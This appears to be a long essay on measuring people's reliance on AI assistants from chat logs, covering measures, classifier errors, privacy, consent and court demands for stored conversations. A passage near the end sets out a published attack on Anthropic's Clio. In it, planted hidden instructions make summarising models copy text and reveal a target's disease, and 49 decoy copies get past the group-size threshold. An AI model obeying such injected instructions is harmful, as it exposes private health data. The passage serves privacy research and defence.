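Message counts are the easiest figure to get from a conversation log, but they are a poor measure of reliance and can even fall as reliance rises. In a June 2026 report from its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared how users produce blog posts and articles in different products. The median conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, an agent mostly for software developers, had one human prompt. Someone who switched from chat to Claude Code would probably send far fewer messages while leaving more of the writing to Claude.

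*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment on software that people could operate themselves or through an assistant. Even participants told to rely on the assistant as much as possible sent it few messages, yet they made the fewest clicks of any group. The paper attributes this to occasional hand-overs to the assistant that had a large effect.

A high message count can also be a sign of care. For its AI Fluency Index, a study of how skilfully people work with AI, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they kept refining the result as in other conversations. Users have more chances to ask questions in longer conversations, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difference, but it gives little reason to think that more messages mean more reliance.

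### Seven measures and their innocent explanations

A team can instead calculate several measures for each person in each month. Each measure can change even if the person's reliance has not grown.

| Measure | What it captures | Innocent explanation for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (active days, conversations, messages) | How often the person turns to the assistant | A busy period, such as exams |
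| Range of topics | How many parts of life the assistant has entered | A house move or a new baby |
| Share of sensitive topics, such as health and money | Whether the person brings it higher-stakes questions | An illness in the family, or fewer conversations about everything else |
| Hand-over | How much of a task, and how many of its decisions, the person leaves to the assistant | The assistant can now do a tedious job that the person mastered long ago |
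| Following suggestions | How far the assistant directs the conversation | The assistant makes more suggestions |
| Questioning and checking | How critically the person treats the output (here a fall would suggest more reliance) | Worse answers; a fall may mean that the person now checks elsewhere |
| Disclosure | How much personal information the person reveals | A task that requires it, such as writing a CV |

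Seasonal swings in volume can be large. According to Anthropic's June report, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A researcher who compared only April with May would see a sharp drop in tax questions.

A topic's share of someone's conversations is hard to interpret because it also depends on how much they use the assistant for other things. Suppose someone has 50 conversations in January, five about health and 25 about programming. If they then move all their programming to a separate coding agent, health rises from 10% to 20% of the remaining conversations, even though they have as many health conversations as before. Reporting the count next to the share shows that their health use hasn't changed.

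*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) measures how much users hand over to Claude in two ways. It classes a conversation as directive if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Separately, Claude rates how much decision-making the user left to it on a scale from 1 to 5. A request to translate a paragraph into French is directive but leaves Claude little to decide. The decision-making rating is closer to what reliance means here, since a person who lets the assistant plan their finances has given up more than one who lets it translate. The rating also varies by product, though. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks.

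To measure whether people follow suggestions, Karnam and colleagues gave GPT-4o each ChatGPT message with the user's reply and asked whether the user had taken up a next step that ChatGPT proposed or supplied information that it requested. Users did so in 18.3% of turns and declined in 24.6%, and in the other 57.1% ChatGPT proposed nothing. It makes more sense to track acceptance as a share of proposals, which here is 18.3 / (18.3 + 24.6), or 43%, because the share of all turns can rise simply because an assistant makes more offers. The definition is also broad enough to count a user who replies "Leeds" when ChatGPT asks which city they are flying from.

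People do much of their checking outside the chat. The framework behind the AI Fluency Index lists 24 behaviours, and Anthropic could observe only 11 of them in conversations. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Perhaps a polished result discourages questions, but users may also have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests also recording clicks on sources, which a browser extension could do.

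How often someone checks answers also depends as much on the person as on the answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that whether users checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and that some people checked regardless of how the answer looked. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) likewise argues against treating checking as simply the opposite of trust. Tracking changes in one person's habits is therefore more useful than comparing different people.

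To measure disclosure, Karnam and colleagues used the categories of EU data protection law, which separates ordinary personal data, such as names and addresses, from special categories, such as health and religion. They found personal data in 35% of conversations. The share was 51% for conversations about health, and also above 50% for job applications and email drafting, where people have to supply names and work histories. A study should therefore compare disclosure within a topic and count the special categories separately.

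### Two formulas for a change in topics

The cosine similarity that Rahmati and colleagues used to compare months of app use works equally well for topics. Suppose a person has ten conversations about email, ten about travel and none about health in January, written (10, 10, 0), and ten about each in October, written (10, 10, 10). The similarity between the months is

S = (10 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 0 × 10) / (√200 × √300) = 0.82

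If every January entry doubles instead, to (20, 20, 0), the similarity is 1 despite the increase in use, so a study of reliance needs to measure volume separately.

Shannon diversity describes how widely one month's conversations spread across topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of conversations about topic i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is 0.69 for two equally common topics and 1.10 for three, so adding health to email and travel raises it by about 0.41.

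The two formulas work best together. If the person stops using the assistant for email and starts using it for health, the topic counts might change from (10, 10, 0) to (0, 10, 10). Diversity would stay at 0.69, while similarity would fall to 0.5. Neither formula accounts for what the topics are. Karnam and colleagues read rising diversity as a possible sign of growing reliance, which is reasonable for someone who adds medication questions to work emails. But a person who asks about a dozen trivial matters scores higher on diversity than one who asks only about a heart condition and a mortgage.

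The diversity score also depends on the number of conversations. Someone with ten equally strong interests has a true diversity of ln 10, or 2.30, but in a month with five conversations the score cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61. If this person starts chatting more often, the score will rise even though their interests haven't changed. Drawing the same number of conversations at random from each month removes most of the problem.

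### What no chat log shows

A chat log does not show whether the person acted on the advice unless they come back and mention it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such mentions in 1.5 million Claude conversations, such as users regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because people can regret following advice without telling the assistant.

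The log also doesn't show whether the person could have managed alone. Appel and colleagues used Claude to estimate this from transcripts, and it rated the user as able to do the task unaided in 88% of conversations. Each rating is a guess about a stranger's abilities and may be based on only a few lines of text.

Measuring reliance properly requires testing people without the assistant. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. Conversations with an AI system improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The conversation log alone would have shown the improvement and missed the decline. Each unaided test contained only four new items,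 which may be enough for a group average but is too few to track an individual.

The way people phrase their requests may indicate how much they rely on an assistant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an assistant and then similar puzzles without it. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time so that the correctness of its help would vary little. Participants who reasoned aloud in the chat tended to do better on the later puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked outright for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These correlations are modest and may partly reflect ability, because even with skilled players excluded, someone who grasps a puzzle quickly may have more reasoning to type. A year-long study could count direct requests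 for solutions each month and use a few unaided tests to check whether the count predicts how well its own participants perform without the assistant.

### Labelling conversations with a language model

All of these measures except volume require reading the conversations. With hundreds of thousands of messages, researchers usually use a classifier for this and give it a written definition of each category. Small technical choices can affect what the classifier finds. For messages of 5,000 characters or more, Hicke and Tomlinson gave their classifier only the first and last 2,500 characters, so it would have missed a health worry in the middle of a very long message.

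Researchers validate a classifier by labelling a sample themselves and comparing their labels with the model's. Two members of Karnam's team labelled 50 conversations containing 262 turns, and another member settled their disagreements. GPT-4o matched the final labels 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for topics to 83% for human-like language in ChatGPT's messages. With 40 topics and only 50 conversations, most topics would have had two examples at most, so this check can't show how reliably the model recognised, say, questions about money.

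Accuracy can also flatter a classifier. If 5% of conversations concern health, a program that never applies the health label is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

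Hicke and Tomlinson used kappa to check a label for whether Copilot had completed the user's task. They both marked the tasks in 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, skipping some conversations that were not in English. They agreed on 62%, but chance alone would have produced about 49%, so kappa was 0.13 / 0.51, or 0.25. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other.

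The two annotators disagreed mostly about conversations with no real task. If a user typed only "Hi" and the assistant asked how it could help, one annotator tended to call the task completed and the other did not. The model's label turned out to reflect mainly how concrete the user's request was, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore interpret the label mainly as a measure of concreteness.

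Accuracy barely distinguishes the two projects. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that across WildChat, the model's completion labels would match their own on 72% and 81% of conversations, which is about as good as Karnam's 77%. The projects differ in how well the human annotators agreed with each other, and Karnam's had an average kappa of 0.84. Karnam and colleagues compare that kappa with the model's accuracy and conclude that the labels were almost as hard for people as for the model. This comparison understates the gap between people and the model. Raw agreement is never lower than kappa, so the annotators agreed with each other at least 84% of the time on average, clearly more often than the model agreed with them.

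### How labelling errors distort a trend

Following a label over time requires two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves without the label. If p is the true share of a topic, the measured share m is

m = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a health classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and health questions really rise from 5% to 10% of conversations. The measured share rises from 8.75% to 12.5%. Both figures are too high because the classifier wrongly labels as health one in twenty of the many conversations about other things. The measured rise is 3.75 points, smaller than the real rise of 5. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general rule that constant errors multiply a difference by sensitivity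 + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. If errors are constant and that factor is positive, the measured change has the right direction but is too small.

Errors that change during the year are much more misleading. If the true share stays at 5% but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the measured share rises from 8.75% to 13.5%. That is a larger increase than a real doubling would produce, and the researchers would wrongly report a surge in health questions.

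Classifier errors distort the measured frequency of rare labels the most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of a category that makes up 0.1% of items. If the classifier wrongly applies that label to just one in a thousand of the other items, the measured share is nearly double the true one. A label for suicidal crises could well be that rare.

Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

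p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the measured 12.5%, this gives 0.075 / 0.75, the true 10%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and it can change a result considerably. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police incident logs, correcting for errors lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%. For homelessness, the estimate fell from 9.7% to 2.9%.

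The correction can increase the error in a measured change if the error rates come from the wrong period. In the false surge example, using January's specificity of 0.95 for both months changes January's 8.75% to 5% and October's 13.5% to 11.3%, so the false rise grows from 4.75 points to 6.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem in comparisons of two AI models. Using one set of error rates for both models' answers to biology questions produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

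Each period therefore needs its own error rates, which are also estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each group separately and carries the uncertainty about the error rates into the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by resampling. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random draw of the data and of the error rates, and reports the spread of the results. A year-long study should resample participants, keeping all of each person's conversations together, instead of single conversations, because one person's conversations resemble each other.

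To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, a team has to hand-check about 430 conversations without the topic in each of the two periods, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A team that checked only 50 per period would usually miss the drop.

The easiest safeguard is to freeze the classifier for the whole year, keeping the same model version, instructions and treatment of long messages. If that is impossible, the team should keep the text and relabel the entire year with one classifier at the end. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label their conversations, whereas their previous report had used Sonnet 4. The share of directive conversations fell from 39% to 32% between the two reports. They had found earlier that switching models tends to have modest effects, so the switch probably doesn't explain the whole fall.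 But they would have to relabel the older conversations to find out how much of the fall came from a change in use.

A company may also retire a model halfway through the year. A team can avoid this by running a model whose files it has downloaded. Even then, accuracy can slip because the conversations change. For example, if an assistant starts adding allergy warnings to its recipes, a frozen classifier may begin to label cooking conversations as health conversations, so the team should still hand-check a fresh random sample every few months.

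### Estimating dependence from text

Psychologists have questionnaires for loneliness, dependence on chatbots and similar states. Some researchers now have a model estimate a person's score from their writing instead of giving them the questionnaire. A year-long study could use this method to get a score every week without interrupting anyone. Mitchell and colleagues support developing such methods but warn that a score may measure only part of the state it is named after, or not measure it at all. They consider scores without proper validation to be weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts.

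The objection is especially strong for an assistant, because people mostly type what the task requires. If a man uses the assistant only for work emails, his logs contain almost no evidence of how lonely he is. If he starts writing about his divorce in June, a model's estimate of his loneliness will probably jump, even if he was lonelier in March and told nobody.

Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate "reliance and dependency" in single conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. A user who writes that they cannot get through the day without the assistant rates as severe. The scale captures need that people express, so someone who hands over every decision without mentioning any need could rate as none. One sign of moderate reliance is taking many of one's problems to the assistant. This is hard to see in a single conversation, but researchers could count it directly in a year-long log.

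Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings across their scales were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard because the scales have only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

A study could test a text-based score by giving participants the real questionnaire several times during the year and checking whether each person's score rises when their questionnaire result does. Agreement across people is not enough, because a score could separate talkative users from reserved ones and still miss how each user changes over time.

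## Privacy and consent when the log is a conversation

LiveLab counted calls and app launches, so it could hash every name and leave every text message on the phone. A chat study measures the text itself, so the researchers, or a program they run, have to read what the person typed. After a year, the log may contain the person's worries about their drinking and the names of colleagues their manager plans to dismiss.

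Replacing the account name with a code is still worthwhile because it lets analysts link an account's records from January to October without knowing whose account it is. But the GDPR treats coded records as personal data if someone could reasonably trace them to the person, which is often possible with conversations.

### What remains after the names are gone

Programs are good at finding identifiers that have a fixed format. Microsoft's filters removed phone numbers, email addresses, ZIP codes, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers before Hicke and Tomlinson received the Copilot conversations. Such filters would not catch an identifying detail that has no fixed format, such as "I'm the only woman in the physics department".

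In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analysed conversations from a Stanford trial in which young adults discussed their careers with an agent built on GPT-4o. They scanned all 17,930 turns for direct identifiers and found none, but the messages still included the names of schools and employers and the first names of friends and relatives. So they published only paraphrases of the conversations and kept the verbatim transcripts within the team.

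The Stanford trial's 185 participants wrote about 47 messages each in a four-day programme. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to InVivoGPT had written about 2,750 each. Over that many messages, details can together identify someone even if no single message does. One message may name the school where a woman teaches, and others her subject and her daughter's first name. Anyone who knows the school could then work out who she is. A year-long study therefore needs stricter precautions than the Stanford trial, even if its own scan also finds nothing.

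Replacing the text with a summary can leave personal details in. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had language models summarise 100 invented medical conversations and told them to leave out identifying information. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries still gave the person's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. A useful summary has to keep some of the topic, but a relative or colleague may be able to recognise someone from an age, a gender and an illness, even without a name.

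### Relatives, patients and employers

Participants can agree to share their own private information, but they also write about people whom nobody has asked for consent. Karnam and colleagues report information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns in InVivoGPT, and business or project information in 11.5%. These are probably percentages of the turns that contained personal data, because the five most common types add up to almost 60%, while only 22% of all turns contained any. If so, information about family or friends appears in about 3% of all turns, or about 21,000 of the 756,000 they analysed.

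Conversation logs may contain medical details about real patients. Annamalai and colleagues reproduce medical messages from the public WildChat collection, including one about a 12-year-old boy admitted after six days of fever. A researcher can't tell from the text whether it is an exam question or notes a doctor pasted in about a real child.

The GDPR normally requires researchers to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. Article 14 makes an exception for research if informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In a chat study, contacting these people could also do harm, since a letter to a participant's mother would reveal that her daughter had discussed her with ChatGPT. A better protection is to replace relatives' names with their roles ("mother") as early as possible and never to analyse the relatives as individuals.

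Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, which include health, sex life, sexual orientation, religious beliefs and political opinions, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. A participant's consent can't cover the mother's illness, so the team needs the research exception or has to remove that information.

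Special-category data is common in chat logs. Health made up 10.1% of InVivoGPT's conversations and mental health another 5.7%, together about one in six. People also reveal such data in short queries. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbot websites handle sensitive questions by typing only "pregnancy test near me", which combines health with a location.

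Employers' secrets are a separate problem, because an employee usually has no right to share them. In *Clio*, Tamkin and colleagues count information that could identify a 15-person business as private, and Anthropic excludes business accounts from this analysis. A year-long study could exclude them too, but it would miss much of the reliance that develops at work and would still collect work documents that people paste into personal accounts. If the team asks the employer for permission, it should get a written agreement that the employer will never see any individual's data.

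### When someone writes about suicide or violence

Researchers have to decide before the study starts what they will do if a participant writes about killing themselves or somebody else. The law may require them to act, depending on the country, the kind of threat and sometimes their profession, and an ethics board may require more. What they can do also depends on how soon they read the message, which could be within minutes if a browser extension uploads conversations continuously, or eight months later if participants donate their chat histories.

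If researchers run the chatbot themselves, they can have it respond to mentions of self-harm without anyone reading the conversation. The agent in the Stanford trial had fixed wording for this, and Nepal and colleagues found that it used the wording in the handful of turns that called for it. A team that records people's use of ChatGPT or Claude can't add such a response and has to rely on the company's.

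A classifier could alert the team instead. At the InVivoGPT donors' average rate, 300 people would send about 1,150 messages a day. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would raise about one false alarm a day. A small team could check the alerts, but someone would need to be on duty every day of the year.

Acting on an alarm also conflicts with hiding identities. A study may separate the people who see the data from those who know the participants, as the Rice team did. An analyst who reads a message about suicide then doesn't know whom to contact. A third person would have to hold the key that links codes to names, with written rules for when to use it.

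A study without staff to read messages as they arrive should tell participants so plainly and give them the number of a crisis line. Promising monitoring and then checking only once a week is probably the worst arrangement, because a participant may believe that someone has read their message and chosen not to respond.

### Court demands for stored conversations

A court can order a company to hand over conversations even if the people who wrote them have nothing to do with the case. The New York Times and other publishers and authors, who are suing OpenAI for using their work to train ChatGPT, wanted chat logs as evidence. Law360 reports that in June 2025 Judge Sidney Stein required OpenAI to keep preserving the logs despite its privacy objections. The publishers asked for 120 million logs. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*,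 OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million ChatGPT logs as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business and university accounts. OpenAI (2025) later objected in court to an order to produce them. Judge Stein ruled against the company on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In March another judge ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

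Stein reasoned partly that users had sent their messages to ChatGPT voluntarily, according to a summary in The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. That argument would apply at least as well to people who gave their messages to researchers. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, also relied on OpenAI's removal of identifying details and on existing court orders protecting the logs. The indirect clues in the Stanford transcripts suggest that removing identifying details would not be enough by itself.

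Courts also demand particular people's conversations. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California told OpenAI to publish the chats that the Tumbler Ridge school shooter, a teenager, had held with ChatGPT. The order came in lawsuits brought by victims, families and the government of British Columbia. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that describes a growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court.

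A research team that stores conversations creates a second copy that a court could demand. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health generally bars researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. Teams whose research qualifies should get one, but it does not protect the company's copy. The consent form should therefore not guarantee that the conversations will stay secret.

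An early deletion date reduces the risk, because nobody can obtain a file that no longer exists, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the results later. A team that knows a lawsuit concerns its data may no longer be free to delete it on schedule. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs.

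### Consent in January for a question in October

A participant might join in January expecting to share recipes and work emails, then find a lump in October and ask the assistant about it. She agreed to share "all conversations", but she wasn't thinking of one like this when she signed.

Companies often rely on much broader consent. Hicke and Tomlinson used the Copilot conversations under Microsoft's privacy statement. In a privacy lawsuit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms and a privacy policy that allow it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Two other users have since sued, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the courts decide, researchers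 can infer very little from a user's acceptance of a product's terms about whether that user would want them to read a health question, such as one about a lump.

Data donation avoids part of the problem because donors have already written everything they agree to share, but they may have forgotten what it contains. InVivoGPT donors had an average of 461 conversations each, and rereading them at ten seconds per exchange would take more than seven hours. A review before upload is more realistic if a program on the donor's computer first lists the conversations by topic and highlights sensitive ones.

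Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed their browser extension, BITE, to request consent again for each part of the browsing record. Participants can see which period a request covers and refuse it without leaving the study. Most of the eight participants reported little concern about the data collection, though one called the research "a bit personal". BITE applied this step only to browsing data, and a year-long study would need it for conversations too.

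Dynamic consent is a system in which participants can keep changing their choices. Asking about every conversation would exhaust participants and constantly remind them of the study. Instead, the extension could show them a monthly screen of what it had recorded, sorted by topic, and keep everything on the device until they approved it. The woman with the lump could then remove that conversation and keep sharing the rest.

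Each monthly renewal should give people a chance to leave, but the losses add up. If 98% of the remaining participants agree each month, about 80% are left after eleven renewals. A team could instead make staying the default after the first month and ask for fresh consent only when something changes, such as when the data will be used for a new purpose or a participant raises a new sensitive topic. This would keep more people in the study, but the classifier that detects sensitive topics would miss some of them.

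### InVivoGPT as a worked case

Karnam and colleagues dealt with many of these problems when they collected InVivoGPT. Participants requested their own data under Article 15 of the GDPR, so they could decide whether to pass it on, and they kept the file that contained their contact details. The researchers told participants about the risks and obtained explicit consent, and their institution's ethics board approved the study. They keep the conversations on secure servers and do not share them. On the board's advice, they will delete the conversations within three years of completing the project, so the earliest donations will exist for considerably longer than three years.

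The $5 payment for conversations comes to about one cent per conversation. The low sum makes it less likely that people donated against their better judgement because they needed the money. But it may also have attracted mainly people who consider their chats harmless or don't think much about privacy.

Karnam and colleagues chose GPT-4o to label the conversations partly because OpenAI already had them, so labelling would not expose them to another company. They also used a university workspace that keeps the data out of model training. The choice is sensible for a study of one product, but if a donor deletes a conversation from ChatGPT after donating it, the researchers may send OpenAI a new copy.

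The approach also works less well for a study of several assistants. The team would have to label ChatGPT conversations with an OpenAI model and Claude conversations with an Anthropic one, and differences between the two classifiers could be mistaken for differences between users. Labeling all the conversations with one model on the team's own servers would avoid this problem without sending the text to any company.

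People also read some of the conversations. Karnam and colleagues looked at the opening question of 50 random conversations per topic and labelled another sample by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. They describe no separate precautions for the relatives, patients or employers mentioned in the conversations. A consent form for a similar study should state that researchers will read a sample, because "a program analyses your chats" would mislead participants.

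### Sending labels instead of text

The most direct remedy is to label conversations on the participant's own device and send only the labels. The research team then never holds the text, so it can't be stolen from them or demanded by a court. For BITE, Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, which they describe as locally deployed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 35 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. A year-long study would probably need a smaller model for its participants' computers, and smaller models tend to make more mistakes.

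Those mistakes would be hard to find, because the researchers could not reread the text. They could ask a small group of volunteers to share full conversations throughout the year and use these to estimate the error rates. But the volunteers may write differently from the other participants, so the error rates may not apply to everyone.

Labels can also be sensitive. A file that records "pregnancy" in March and "miscarriage" in May contains health data without a single word the person wrote. Broad categories such as "health" reveal less, but they can't distinguish a question about sunscreen from one about an overdose. Participants could choose how much to share:

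| What the participant shares | What the study can measure | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every measure, including ones the team thinks of later | Indirect identifiers, other people's lives and work secrets |
| Labels and times | Topics and other categories chosen in advance | Sensitive labels, especially in combination |
| Times and message counts | Volume only | When the person is awake, working or away |

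### Group sizes, Clio and an attack on it

Some safeguards apply only when results are published. Hicke and Tomlinson published only figures that combined more than 200 users. This rule works for a company with millions of users but severely limits what a study with a small panel can report. InVivoGPT had 109 women and 183 men, so under the same rule Karnam and colleagues could not have published a separate figure for either group.

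A minimum group size can also fail to protect privacy when someone compares two results. Suppose a study reports that 31 of 202 participants asked about depression, then corrects this to 30 of 201 after one person withdraws. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this person asked about depression, even though both groups had more than 200 people.

Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing Claude conversations, first uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details. It then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A second model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any descriptions that still contain them. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions from a test on 5,000 conversations. Clio was also cheap to run, costing about $49 for 100,000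 conversations.

The weakness is that all of this depends on language models following instructions. Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio and tried to extract the disease from one person's conversation, assuming that the attacker already knew the person's age, gender and at least one symptom. The attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker writes a message that contains these known details, so that the system groups it with the target's conversation.
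2. The message also contains hidden instructions. They tell the first model to copy the text unchanged and the second to reveal the target's disease.
3. The attacker submits 49 copies. The copied system discards groups of fewer than 50, so this group survives only if the target's conversation joins it.
4. When the descriptions appear, the attacker searches them for the known details and reads off the disease.

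In tests with Claude models, where the target's conversation was mixed in with 1,000 real ones, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets. Guessing from the known details alone found it for 22%. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description matched, gave an answer for 17% of targets and was always right. The attack became much harder as the collection grew. With five known symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

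The targets were invented, and these runs left out Clio's final check, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately and found unreliable. One of the three researchers works at Google, which has developed competing systems. Sampling is the largest practical obstacle to the attack. If Anthropic analysed one conversation in a hundred, an attacker would need about 4,900 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being there. Annamalai and colleagues accept that the protection depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert so many conversations, but argue that attackers already operate on that scale.

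An outsider can't insert messages into a panel's logs, but researchers typically analyse every conversation in a panel, so a participant who wanted to expose another would not have to rely on their own conversations being sampled. Two members of the same household should therefore not both take part if the team plans to publish model-written descriptions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces trust in a model's summaries with a mathematical limit. The system adds random noise to its results so that one person's data can hardly change what it publishes. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in whether one person is included, then for every possible result

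P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person's data makes any result at most about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. Even an attacker who knows everything about the other participants can therefore learn only a limited amount about that person.

*Urania* (2025) applies this to summaries of chatbot use. It groups conversations and counts keywords with added noise, so the guarantee holds even if the language model makes mistakes. *SHIP* (2026) presents a system with the same kind of guarantee for structured results.

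The noise is a serious problem for a panel but a minor one for a company. Suppose a study publishes how many people asked about health in each of twelve months, with a total ε of 1. One person can change all twelve counts by 1, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17, to each count. If 30,000 of a company's users asked about health, an error of 17 is negligible. If 30 of a panel's 300 participants did, the published figure could easily be 15 or 45, and the noise could hide a real doubling over the year.

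A long study also has to check whether a differential privacy guarantee covers each person or, as in some systems, only each conversation. The ε values for a person's conversations add up, so an ε of 0.1 per conversation becomes about 46 for someone with 461 conversations, which is no meaningful protection. A small panel will usually do better to restrict who sees the data and publish few breakdowns. It could use differential privacy only for datasets it releases to the public.

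### What private people leave out

These protections all let people withhold data, and what they withhold is rarely random. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long studies raise concerns about surveillance and are biased towards people who are willing to take part. Someone who asks an assistant about an affair has more reason to refuse than someone who uses it for spreadsheets, so such a study probably underestimates sensitive use from the start.

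A stable bias of this kind would lower the measured level of sensitive use but distort a trend much less. The bigger problem is that people's willingness to be logged can change during the year. Suppose health questions rise from 5% to 10% of conversations. In January participants pause the logger for a fifth of them, and by October, when the questions have become more serious, for three fifths. For every 100 conversations, the logger records 4 health conversations out of 99 in January and 4 out of 94 in October. The measured share rises only from 4.0% to 4.3%, so the researchers would miss the doubling.

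The reverse can happen if participants gradually forget about the logger and pause it less. The record would then show a rise in personal questions only because participants had grown more comfortable with the study. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offer private or temporary chats, which are not kept in the user's history. People may well use these chats for their most sensitive questions, and a donated history would not include them.

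A pause button is still worth having, because people without one may leave the study or take their private questions elsewhere. The extension should record only when each pause starts and ends. If pauses become longer in the autumn, researchers can report how much the result would change if participants had asked a health question during every pause. Participants could also choose a reason from a short list, such as "someone else's information" or "too personal", without revealing the topic.

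Refusals are harder to study because people who decline never take part. The team could use a short anonymous questionnaire to ask them how often they use an assistant and whether they discuss health with it. The team could also randomly offer people either the full-text or the labels-only version of the study. If many more accept the labels-only version, privacy concerns are keeping people out, and comparing the two groups' topics would give a rough idea of what the full-text study is missing.

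### Leaving the research to the companies

The best privacy argument for letting an AI company do this research is that it already has the conversations, so participants don't have to give a copy to a second organisation. Nobody is scared off by a consent form, either. The samples are also far larger, so minimum group sizes and added noise have little effect on the results.

Outsiders, however, can't check a company's results. They don't know which analyses it left unpublished, and they can't read the conversations to see whether the labels are right. Tamkin and colleagues name competition as a reason companies hold back usage data. A company also has an interest in whether the public believes its product makes people dependent.

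Anthropic has tried a compromise. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each used about 250,000 conversations from Claude's website, and the evaluator METR used about as many from Claude Code. Anthropic paid for these analyses, reviewed every group description before sharing it, and published the aggregate data.

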